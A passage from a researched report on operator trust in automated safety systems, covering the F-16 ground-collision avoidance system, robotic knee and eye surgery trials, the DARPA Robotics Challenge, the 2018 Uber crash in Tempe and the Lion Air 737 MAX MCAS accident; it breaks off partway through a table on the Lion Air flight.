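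Even people who watch a recovery may not know whether the pilot or the system made it. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard maneuver, and the system started to pull the F-16 out of its dive. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. The instructor told Air Combat Command that it was impossible to know at first whether the student or the system had saved the jet. They worked it out afterward from the head-up display recording.

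A dozen saves are strong evidence that the system works, but too few to show how often it works. Even with no failures, 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 78 percent. The designers' figure of up to 98 percent refers to crashes that happened before the system existed.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 crash in South Korea that the system did not prevent. Eleven seconds after takeoff, the aircraft had a partial electrical failure, and within half a minute it began to lose essential systems, including Auto-GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot where the horizon is. A single fault therefore made the pilot more likely to become disoriented and removed the protection against it.

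A fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020 is harder to classify. The pilot was flying at night, in bad weather and without working GPS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation*. The U.S. Air Force's report (2021) found that the pilot became disoriented and failed to recover. The aircraft banked to as much as 135 degrees, well past vertical, and reached about 600 knots. Six months earlier, the system had pulled an F-22 out of a dive in Alaska after its pilot became disoriented and banked to the same angle.

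Concluding that the system failed in Michigan would require evidence that it was on the aircraft and working. Around 2022, only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had it, and it relies on GPS. Koltai and colleagues had already heard pilots gossip that the system didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. False stories like this can lower trust just as real failures do, especially among pilots who have never seen a recovery.

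The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Nearly all of its F-35As have a version, and the US Navy is about to install one on its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports. The F-22 has a simpler version in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude. This works well over water, but over mountains the pilot has to set the minimum above the tallest peak or accept less protection. Pilots' trust in one version may therefore be misplaced in another with almost the same name.

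### Do pilots fly more aggressively?

Koltai and colleagues found some evidence that pilots will take more risks with the system on board. Three of the 15 test pilots said the system would change how they fly, and one reported flying lower and more comfortably because of it.

With only 15 pilots in the sample, a count of three is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. A change in flying is also not necessarily reckless, since a pilot with a dependable safety system could reasonably accept a little more risk in a maneuver that matters. But these pilots knew the system's limits unusually well.

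The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons would make this worse. Some valued them because they gave pilots a chance to recover before the system did. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who test new designs mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test whether equipment is ready for service wanted them on. The field study didn't settle the argument, but Ho and colleagues also found that the cue could change how operational pilots fly.

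Supporters may have encouraged pilots to treat the system as a combat tool by promoting it as an improvement for combat as well as safety. They promoted it this way because combat equipment often gets funding ahead of safety equipment, and because some decision makers believed that good pilots don't crash.

Flying by the chevrons would use up the margin that the designers set aside for errors in the map and sensors. It could also bring back nuisance recoveries. The designers measured the 1.5 seconds with pilots who judged for themselves when to pull up, and assumed that pilots would keep flying as before. If pilots became comfortable closer to the ground, recoveries that once seemed timely would start to seem early, and pilots would have a new reason to switch the system off.

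The count of saves can't rule out the possibility that more aggressive flying has cancelled much of the system's benefit, because it would include any pilot who was in danger only because the system had encouraged them to fly low. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons. The Air Force could also compare minimum heights on the same training routes before and after it installed the system. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence is a few candid remarks, which are enough to take the possibility seriously but not to establish it.

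### What carries over to robots

The case for acting without the operator's consent is the one that applies best to robots. Brill and colleagues contrast Auto-GCAS with a 2015 US Army helicopter crash that killed 11 people. The crew became disoriented in fog at night and set up the automatic hover, but engaged it far too late. Brill and colleagues blame distrust of automation, though a disoriented crew might also be late because they don't realize how much trouble they are in. In either case, help that the operator must request can arrive too late, whether the machine is a helicopter or a robot.

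The hazard is less clear in robot tasks. Apart from landing, a fighter pilot almost never wants to touch the ground, so a last-moment recovery is rarely wrong. A robot that fits parts together or holds tissue has to make contact to do its job, and software can't always tell useful contact from harmful contact. Automatically avoiding other aircraft poses a similar problem, because pilots deliberately fly close together in combat training. Interviewers asked more than 160 fighter pilots about such a system, and many of the pilots' concerns were familiar, including interference at the wrong moment.

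Automatic ground-collision avoidance can rely on a stored map because terrain does not move. To avoid collisions with each other, aircraft have to exchange their positions continuously, and in 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the lack of a suitable data link was delaying a combined ground and air system. Tracking movement is harder for a surgical robot, because tissue moves and deforms but does not transmit its position.

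The pilots are also unusual because their training teaches them to doubt new equipment until they have seen it work reliably, and because they already know the recovery maneuver. A new operator of an underwater robot may have neither advantage, and could mistake a correct intervention for a fault or trust the filter after only one week without problems.

Robot designers can still copy the method of measuring a nuisance budget. Suppose surgeons in a simulator drive a tool toward a blood vessel at 50 mm/s and, on average, begin to brake 7.5 mm away. If the tool needs 2.5 mm to stop, the budget is the remaining 5 mm, or 0.1 seconds of travel. A last-resort filter that allowed for a position error of 3 mm and a delay of 100 milliseconds would need 8 mm, so it would brake before the surgeons wanted it to. The designer would learn this before any surgeon had a reason to switch the filter off.

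## Trials and interviews from robotic surgery

Surgeons who cut bone with a robot can reach its safety limit in every operation, whereas most F-16 pilots never see their aircraft's limit activate. Robots assist in 6 percent of knee replacements in the UK, 16 percent in the US and 42 percent in Australia, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. These operations are common enough for researchers to run sizable clinical trials.

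### The boundary in the operating room

At the boundary, a surgeon using the Mako arm feels resistance and gets visual and audible signals, and the system can switch the saw off, according to *Mako Total Knee*, a summary by the manufacturer, Stryker. A similar Chinese robot, YUANHUA-TKA, shows the state of each cut on a screen that the surgeon has to keep watching. *Safety and Effectiveness of Robotic-Arm Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Yuan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) explains that green means there is still bone to remove, white means the cut is right, and red means it is too deep. The saw loses power if the cut is too deep or the blade touches the boundary.

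Cutting the saw's power resembles a last-resort filter, but it leaves the operator with much more control than the fighter system does. The surgeon still holds the arm and can pull it back after the saw stops.

YUANHUA-TKA's software drafts the plan that sets the boundary, and the surgeon can then change the implant or the amount of bone to remove. With Mako, the surgeon can also adjust the plan during the operation, for example after testing how loose the ligaments are. A surgeon who thinks the boundary is in the wrong place can therefore move it, and so has one less reason to switch it off.

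### When a tracking marker shifts

The robot's camera tracks markers on pins that the surgeon has fixed into the thighbone and shinbone, not the bones themselves. Before cutting, the surgeon touches a series of points on the bone with a probe, and the software uses them to line up the CT model with the real knee, a step called registration.

If a marker later shifts on its bone, the software processes the shift as bone movement and moves the boundary to match. Yuan and colleagues placed their pins 10 cm from the incision. If a marker tilted by one degree about a point 10 cm from the cut, the boundary would tilt by one degree and move by about 1.7 mm, and the surgeon would feel the usual firm resistance in the wrong place.

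Current robots typically don't check independently that the registration is valid, according to Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*. An error therefore leads to a misplaced implant unless the system or the surgeon detects it. Neither has detected errors dependably so far. One automated check from 2015 failed in more than 6 percent of cases. In an earlier spine-surgery experiment by Cho's group, people inspecting images of the alignment told larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking.

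Measuring the removed bone with calipers can reveal a misplaced boundary, but only after the first cut. Touching a known landmark with the probe again before each cut would catch some shifts earlier, but would take a little more time.

### Accuracy against the plan

When registration is good, the saw follows the plan closely. In *Accuracies of bone resection, implant position, and limb alignment*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured cuts that one experienced surgeon made with the Mako arm in a study of 36 patients. Of 192 measurements, 176 were within 1 mm of the plan, and the largest error was 2.4 mm. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this accuracy came from the robot.

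*Robotic-arm assisted total knee arthroplasty is associated with improved accuracy* (Zhang, Ndou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 studies, none of them randomized, and found that surgeons placed implants closer to the plan with the robot than by hand. In one study, the leg's final alignment was off by an average of 1.5 degrees with the robot and 3.2 degrees without it.

The advantage was smaller in RACER-Knee, a randomized British trial whose results came out in August 2026. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports an average error of 2.0 degrees with the robot and 2.8 degrees without it. On a 40 cm shinbone, the 0.8-degree difference moves the ankle by about 5.6 mm. The leg can end up off plan even when the saw stays inside the boundary, because the surgeon still seats and cements the implant by hand.

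Evidence that the boundary protects soft tissue is less direct. Non-randomized studies have reported less accidental damage with a robot. In a randomized trial of 60 patients, Yuan and colleagues found that two blood markers of inflammation were slightly lower three days after robotic surgery, which could reflect less injury. But blood loss, pain and opioid use did not differ significantly. The British trial also found similar early pain, opioid use and time to discharge in both groups, so if the robot spared tissue, it made little difference to how patients felt.

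### Whether patients do better

RACER-Knee tested whether greater accuracy helps patients. Between December 2021 and December 2023, it randomly assigned 168 people to surgery with the Mako arm and 171 to surgery with standard instruments. All 33 surgeons, at ten hospitals, had used the robot before.

Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had received robotic surgery. All patients had the same CT scan, and surgeons made two extra 1 cm cuts on the shins of those in the standard group to match the marks left by the robot's pins. The University of Warwick's *RACER Information for Participants* told patients that they would learn their group only after the results came out, about three years after their operation.

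The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which measures how much patients forget their artificial knee in daily life. After a year, the average was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it, according to HealthDay's *Robotic Arm-Assisted TKR Offers Similar Outcome to Conventional TKR* (2026). The adjusted difference was 1.5 points in favor of standard surgery, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.5 points in its favor to 4.5 points in favor of the robot. The researchers had looked for a 12-point benefit from the robot. The interval rules out a benefit that large and makes even a 5-point benefit unlikely.

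Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more. Stryker covered the extra cost of the robotic surgery in the trial but took no part in analyzing the results.

Other studies have been more favorable. HealthDay's *AAOS* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,154 patients at one US institution, where those who had robotic surgery were more likely to be satisfied. Among patients under 75, 93.5 percent were satisfied with the robot and 84.6 percent without it. The study was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in ways the analysis did not account for. Patients who know a robot was used may also expect a better result and rate it more highly.

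Randomized trials don't all agree either. In *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues reported preliminary one-year results that favored a handheld robot. Yuan and colleagues found better everyday function scores with the YUANHUA-TKA robot at one year, but no significant difference in pain, stiffness or a second, broader knee score. They compared so many outcomes that a few could have differed by chance.

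RACER-Knee's chief investigators also helped write Sodhi, Eaton-Brown and colleagues' *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (2025), a meta-analysis published nine months before the trial's results. For the Mako robotic arm, RACER-Knee deserves more weight than the earlier studies because it was larger than most of them and its patients did not know which group they were in. It is weaker evidence about other designs. NICE, which advises the health service in England, also lists "indirect" knee robots such as Zimmer Biomet's ROSA, which positions a guide for the surgeon's saw.

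One explanation for RACER-Knee's result is that surgeons don't yet know the best plan for each knee. The trial let them choose how to align the leg, and Vaishya points out that carrying out an imperfect plan more precisely won't improve the outcome. The trial is therefore a reason to trust the arm to follow the plan more closely than a surgeon using standard instruments would, but not a reason to expect patients to feel better as a result.

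Benefits could still appear later if more accurately placed implants last longer, and the researchers will follow their patients for ten years. Early registry data show no such benefit. *Effect of Robotic Assistance on Early Revisions and Aseptic Loosening in Cementless Total Knee Arthroplasty* covered 9,220 knee replacements without bone cement in Americans aged 65 and over. The odds of a repeat operation within two years, a short time in the life of an artificial knee, were similar with and without a robot, according to PR Newswire's *Research Finds Robotic Assistance in Cementless Total Knee Arthroplasty Does Not Improve* (2024).

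### A learning curve of seven operations

A surgical team can get used to a robot quickly. Kayani, Konan and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic-arm assisted total knee arthroplasty has a learning curve of seven cases*, followed one surgeon through 60 conventional knee replacements and then the surgeon's first 60 with the Mako arm. The first seven robotic operations averaged 89 minutes and the other 53 averaged 67. Accuracy did not change significantly, with the leg's alignment off by an average of 1.6 degrees in the first ten robotic operations and 1.3 degrees in the last ten.

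The researchers also measured anxiety with a six-item questionnaire. The surgeon, anesthetists, nurses and operating department practitioner all scored significantly higher before the first seven robotic operations than before later ones. After those seven, according to Zhang and colleagues' review, the team was no more anxious about robotic operations than about conventional ones.

Anxiety fell even though the robot was about as accurate at the start as at the end. The team may have undertrusted the arm at first, but the early operations were also slower and the equipment was new, and either could make people anxious even if they had no doubts about the boundary. Most of the team never held the saw, and they answered the questionnaire before each operation, so their scores reflect how they felt about the work ahead, not how the surgeon behaved at the boundary.

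Feeling at ease after seven operations also does not show that the team could recognize a rare fault. If a marker shifted in one operation in 100, a surgeon would have a 55 percent chance of completing 60 operations without it happening.

### Shared autonomy inside the eye

Retinal surgeons may need to put a needle into a blood vessel less than 100 micrometers wide, about the size of an average hand tremor. In *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, Marinho, Koyama and colleagues (2025) tested whether robots could help. Six surgeons, each with more than ten years' experience, used a needle to touch five targets at the back of a model eye.

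The surgeons worked by hand, by teleoperating two robot arms, and with an assisted method in which they steered only the needle while the robot moved the light guide. In both robotic methods, virtual fixtures kept the instruments from colliding and the light guide from touching the inside of the eye. The table gives the median results.

| Measure | By hand | Teleoperated | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
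| Distance from target | 200 micrometers | 100 micrometers | 100 micrometers |
| Time | 46 s | 72 s | 75 s |
| Average force on the retina | 25 mN | 61 mN | 38 mN |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 |

The only significant difference was that surgeons were more accurate with the assisted method than by hand. A preliminary test of all three methods together found no significant differences in any measure. Surgeons were about as accurate with plain teleoperation as with assistance, so the gain probably came mostly from the robot's steadiness rather than from sharing the work. The surgeons commented that they hardly needed to move the light in this task, so there was little to assist with.

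The virtual fixtures restricted where the instruments could go but not how hard the needle could press on the retina. One surgeon's force averaged 27 millinewtons by hand, 219 when teleoperating without assistance and 180 with it. Others pressed about as gently with the robot as without it. Six surgeons are too few to show whether the robot generally increases force, but a designer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed that it might.

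Marinho and colleagues also gave 12 engineering students ten attempts each, with four students per method. Those with assistance reached a consistent level of accuracy faster than those working by hand, and their workload fell faster. The level the students would eventually reach did not differ significantly between methods. The study did not measure trust.

Cataract surgeons operate at the front of the eye to replace a cloudy lens. In *A Shared Control Approach to Robot-Assisted Cataract Surgery Training for Novice Surgeons*, Varga and Poncelet (2025) designed a cone-shaped virtual fixture that pulls a trainee's control handle toward the right place for the incision. The pull grows stronger near the eye. In a simulator, the average time per incision fell from 11.5 seconds without help to 8.2 seconds with the new guidance.

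The paper's abstract refers to students, but the only participant was one person with no medical training, who made 12 incisions. The trial therefore checked that the system works, and its result isn't evidence about surgeons. It also doesn't show that the guidance teaches anything, because a trainee might just follow the pull, as the drone operators may have done with the force on their control stick.

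### Interviews with surgeons and patients

Interviews give some idea of why surgeons might hold back from a robot they consider good. In *Human-robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership*, Merdin-Uygur, Öztürkcan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 health professionals in various surgical roles. The participants thought robots made surgery more precise and efficient, but they also described tensions over professional autonomy, control and responsibility. They said they trusted the technology but deliberately kept some distance from it to preserve human authority. Some experienced the robot as an extension of themselves.

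This distance makes reliance harder to study. A surgeon who takes over a step to stay in charge would look the same in the robot's logs as one who doubts the robot. An engineer who treated both as undertrust might try to reassure them with accuracy figures, which would not help a surgeon concerned about responsibility.

Patients also want the surgeon to stay in charge. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at a US hospital. They asked about robots that could make some decisions and movements without the surgeon's control. Fifty-six percent were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have surgery with such a robot, but only 14 percent were if the robot controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

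All 50 patients expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot operated. Patients feared that surgeons would come to depend on robots and lose the skill to finish an operation if one failed. That fear is reasonable, since a surgeon who rarely operates by hand gets less practice for such a failure. Researchers could test for this loss of skill by comparing surgeons' manual operations before and after several years of mostly robotic work.

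The 56 percent figure is weak evidence of what patients would actually do. The operation was hypothetical, and the interviewers had described some benefits of the robots before asking. Many patients also said their surgeon's recommendation would influence them, so a real decision might depend more on trust in the surgeon than on trust in the robot. A patient's trust also differs in kind from an operator's, because a patient under anesthesia can't override the robot.

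Surgeons' statements are hard to compare with their behavior because the interviews and the clinical trials involved different people, and neither recorded what surgeons did at the boundary. Robot logs could record how hard a surgeon pushed against the boundary, how often the saw lost power and how often the surgeon changed the plan. But researchers could not tell from these numbers whether the surgeon was right to rely on the boundary each time.

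A cadaver experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could ask surgeons how much they trust the arm, secretly shift a marker in some knees, and record who checks the registration before cutting. If surgeons who reported more trust checked less often and missed more shifts, reported trust would predict overtrust. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell from high reported trust whether a surgeon checks every cut or none.

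### Robots that carry out steps by themselves

The surgeon still holds the saw when a knee robot enforces a boundary, but researchers have begun to automate whole steps of other operations. Marinho and colleagues also had their robots touch the five targets in the model eye without an operator. The median error was 60 micrometers, but a run took more than four minutes. The team needed seven attempts to get five successful runs, and even in those five, the needle failed to reach 8 of the 25 targets.

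The researchers attribute the failed runs to problems such as bubbles and damage from using the same model repeatedly, which interfered with the image processing. Even if they are right, blood or debris could also obscure the view in a real eye.

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University automated a longer procedure. *SRT-H* describes how their robot, with no one steering it, successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery in all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on outside the body. This is impressive for soft tissue, which varies and deforms far more than bone. But eight successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 69 percent, and organs on a bench don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

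As robots take over such steps, surgeons become supervisors. Cho and colleagues argue that surgeons then need to keep track of the situation, quickly judge the system's confidence, and be able to interrupt it without disrupting the operation. Their review groups ways to support this by the robot's sensing, planning and movement.

For sensing, the robot could show the uncertainty of the registration in each part of the surgical field, so that the surgeon knows where to trust the registration. For planning, it could present its decisions as steps that the surgeon can question or override. For movement, it could preview a motion in simulation before carrying it out, or reduce its own autonomy when its confidence is low.

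Showing surgeons where the registration is uncertain seems especially useful for calibrating trust, because it is more specific than a single confidence score for the whole robot. But researchers have mostly evaluated registration methods on accuracy, and less often on whether surgeons can tell when the registration is wrong. And a robot that hasn't detected a shifted marker would have no basis for reducing its own autonomy.

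A stop button may not be enough either. Marinho's autonomous robot moved sideways at about 0.2 mm per second, so if a surgeon took one second to notice an error and stop the robot, the needle would travel 200 micrometers, twice the width of a small retinal vessel. Stopping can also leave the patient in danger, such as when a robot has cut an artery and the clip hasn't held. The surgeon therefore needs to be ready to finish the step by hand, a skill the patients feared surgeons would lose.

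### What adverse-event reports leave out

Trials are usually too small to measure rare harm. In RACER-Knee, 16 patients in each group, a little over 9 percent, had a serious adverse event. The researchers concluded that robotic surgery seemed as safe as standard surgery, but with groups of this size, the true difference in event rates could be about six percentage points in either direction.

Regulators' databases cover far more operations. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013 about robots for minimally invasive surgery, including 144 reports of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. Most of these robots were teleoperated and had no planned boundary like a knee robot's, so the figures provide little evidence about whether such boundaries fail.

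The number of reports is also a poor measure of risk. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain events to the FDA, but surgeons and patients report voluntarily, and many events never reach the database. Suppose two robots each have 20 reports of injury. If people report one in ten injuries involving the first robot and half of those involving the second, the true numbers are 200 and 40. A report also doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm.

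People can only report failures they notice. A broken saw is obvious, but if a marker shifts, the arm still moves smoothly and the boundary still feels firm. The knee may end up a few degrees off plan without anyone connecting this to the robot. Hospitals could find more of these cases by routinely comparing X-rays taken after surgery with the plan. If they told surgeons about large differences, surgeons would find out how often their own boundaries had been in the wrong place, which they cannot tell from the feel of the arm or a database of complaints.

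## Deployment reports and accident investigations

If a surgical robot fails, the surgeon is beside the patient and can finish the operation by hand, but an operator may have no way to reach a robot that falls over inside a damaged reactor building. Robot operations at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 showed how hard such work is, and DARPA, the US defense research agency, responded with a contest for disaster robots. The finals, held in June 2015, are old evidence of what robots can do, but they are a useful record of operators under pressure because many teams later explained what had gone wrong.

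Twenty-three teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Each had an hour to complete eight tasks with a robot that carried its own power supply. The tasks included driving a car, turning a valve and using a drill. To imitate a real disaster, the organizers degraded the connection between robots and operators for much of the challenge. Ten teams scored more than half the points.

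### What disaster-robot crews delegated

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues gathered the teams' accounts and reviewed video of the event. They found that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, and that the leading teams divided the work between operator and robot in much the same way. An operator marked the part of an image or 3D scan that contained an object, such as a valve. The software often worked out the object's exact position and size, then followed a plan written for that task. Legged robots planned their own steps and kept their own balance, though operators could adjust the footsteps. If everything went well, the operator typically only had to locate objects.

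This division suits a poor connection. A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, which nobody can do through a delayed link, but an operator can take several seconds to recognize a valve without causing a fall.

When something went wrong, operators wanted to step in at whatever level the problem required. They might choose a different task, slow the robot down, mark a new grasp, move the hand directly, or turn a single joint. According to The Robot Report, the second-place team used a sliding scale of autonomy so that an operator could take over when the robot seemed stuck. The fourth-place team relied more on direct control and had nine people operate its robot during different tasks.

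*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober et al., 2017) compared the teams' methods with their results. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors. Boston Engineering (2022) also links success to training and to simulating a motion before carrying it out. These are correlations among a small number of teams, and a team with a good interface may also have had a better robot.

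### Operator errors and a robot that froze

All six top teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no robot that lost control simply because it moved too fast, but hurrying caused problems for the operators. The researchers had entered the contest thinking the robots were the main problem, but came to believe it was the operators.

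The six-out-of-six result may make the operators seem less reliable than they were. If an operator gives 200 commands in a run and has a 99.5 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance of at least one error is 63 percent in one run and 87 percent in two. A team could therefore make a serious mistake even with very dependable operators. The teams' accounts don't include the number of commands given, so an error rate can't be calculated.

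Robots and their software also caused failures. Three teams had software bugs that extensive testing had missed, and one robot fell after its estimate of the ground height was off by 4 cm. Even when an operator gives a bad command, accepting it without checking is partly a software failure.

In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe software they built to detect a likely catastrophic failure, stop the robot and let a remote operator intervene. The software estimated the outside forces on the robot and used them to predict whether the robot was about to fall. During a rehearsal, the cage around the robot's head caught on a door frame. The software detected the unexpected sideways force and kept both of the robot's feet on the ground instead of starting the next step. In a drilling task, the robot was slowly pushing itself over when the software froze it, and the operator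 then moved it back to safety.

The team needed a signal that warned of falls early enough without being too sensitive. The position of the robot's center of mass usually gave a warning too late because it ignored how fast the robot was tipping. The center of pressure under its feet gave too many false alarms. The team chose a measure that accounted for both speed and outside forces, and it prevented several falls in practice and in the contest.

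This safety filter's last step is to request the operator's help. It works because a robot standing on both feet can usually stop and wait, so a false alarm only causes a delay. The request also gives the operator a specific reason to pay attention while they can still act.

Stopping also makes sense when the connection fails, and the robot's response has to be programmed in advance because its operator can't reach it. Atkeson's team lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes on the second day. The team understood that another team's robot, CHIMP, lost contact while driving and crashed the car, although its software could easily have stopped the car.

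The contest did not measure trust, but two teams with the same type of humanoid robot skipped most of the tasks in a rehearsal because the organizers did not allow safety ropes. Atkeson's team admitted that it lacked faith in its software and robot and feared that a fall would wreck the machine. This caution was reasonable, because behaviors that worked perfectly in a laboratory often failed on a supposedly identical course elsewhere. But a team that always uses a rope learns less about when its robot will fall. Some teams had banned ropes early in development because they thought ropes made operators too cautious.

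### Tempe: a car that waited for its operator

A car at full speed can't stop instantly and wait for help. On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One operator sat in the driver's seat and could take control at any time by steering, braking or accelerating. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

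| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down toward a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency, holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
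| About 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before it identified the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The designers had also not built the software to predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, even though its operators regularly encountered people who did.

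Uber had restricted emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set rate, the software waited one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

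Uber had a reasonable argument for avoiding needless braking, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is easier to hit from behind. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the roughly 18 months before the accident, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB did not attribute these to false alarms. The agency accepted that a short pause could be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake for an unavoidable collision, after Uber had also removed other protections.

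The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the restrictions affected the impact speed. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut its speed from 43 mph to about 17 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing only the one-second wait would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised this limit to four times its original value, which, without the wait, would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The limit on braking buildup therefore mattered a great deal, although the wait is better known.

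Uber's software turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. In 17, its system would have slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but an independent test on a closed course also found that a standard car would have avoided a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

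### The monitor as a safety device

These decisions left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, helped by a simpler tablet. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road.

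An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, according to the NTSB. The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of this risk as a contributing factor.

Investigators ruled out inadequate knowledge of the system as a factor in the failure. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and pedestrians crossing in unexpected places, and had ridden this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Knowing that a machine can fail evidently doesn't keep a person attentive through dozens of uneventful trips.

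The NTSB described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means watching a machine too little, usually because it rarely fails. The recordings are strong evidence that the operator relied on the car too much, but weaker evidence about trust, because the operator might have felt sure that the car would stop or might have been bored and not thought about it. In an interview, the operator said they had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

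Uber also had reason to know that the problem was not limited to one operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked the camera recordings infrequently. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Two earlier crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018, involved ordinary drivers of cars that could steer and control their speed but needed constant supervision. The NTSB included inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of both. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and alert them if they weren't. The Tempe crash makes that recommendation more persuasive, because professional training and a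 rule against phones had not kept the operator attentive.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. These measures address the kind of distraction that occurred in Tempe, but the camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is also thinking about it.

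Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and limited its tests to 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. Driving slowly makes it much easier to avoid false alarms and still stop in time. A car traveling at 25 mph that waits a full second and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 20 meters, while a car traveling at 45 mph needs about 29 meters even if it brakes immediately at the same rate.

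### The 737 MAX: a function that kept acting

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to improve handling when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps up.

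Like a safety limit, MCAS raises the question of how far a machine should act against its operator, though it was not strictly a safety limit. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On this flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly.

As the aircraft lifted off, the faulty reading set off a false stall warning that shook the captain's control column. It also made the two pilots' displays show different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to trim the nose down, turning the stabilizer so that the aircraft tended to dive.

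The captain could interrupt MCAS by trimming the nose up with an electric switch, but this also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds after the captain released the switch. After the crew retracted the flaps for a second time, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. Each time, the captain trimmed the nose back up, roughly holding the aircraft's altitude. The first officer was working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the main danger.

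The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning the need to trim constantly. The captain's corrections had kept the aircraft under control, but they had also hidden how much correction it needed. The table shows what happened next. A lower trim setting means a stronger tendency to dive.

| Seconds before recording ended | MCAS trims nose down | First officer trims nose up | Trim after MCAS acts | Pull on the controls |
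|---|---|---|---|---|
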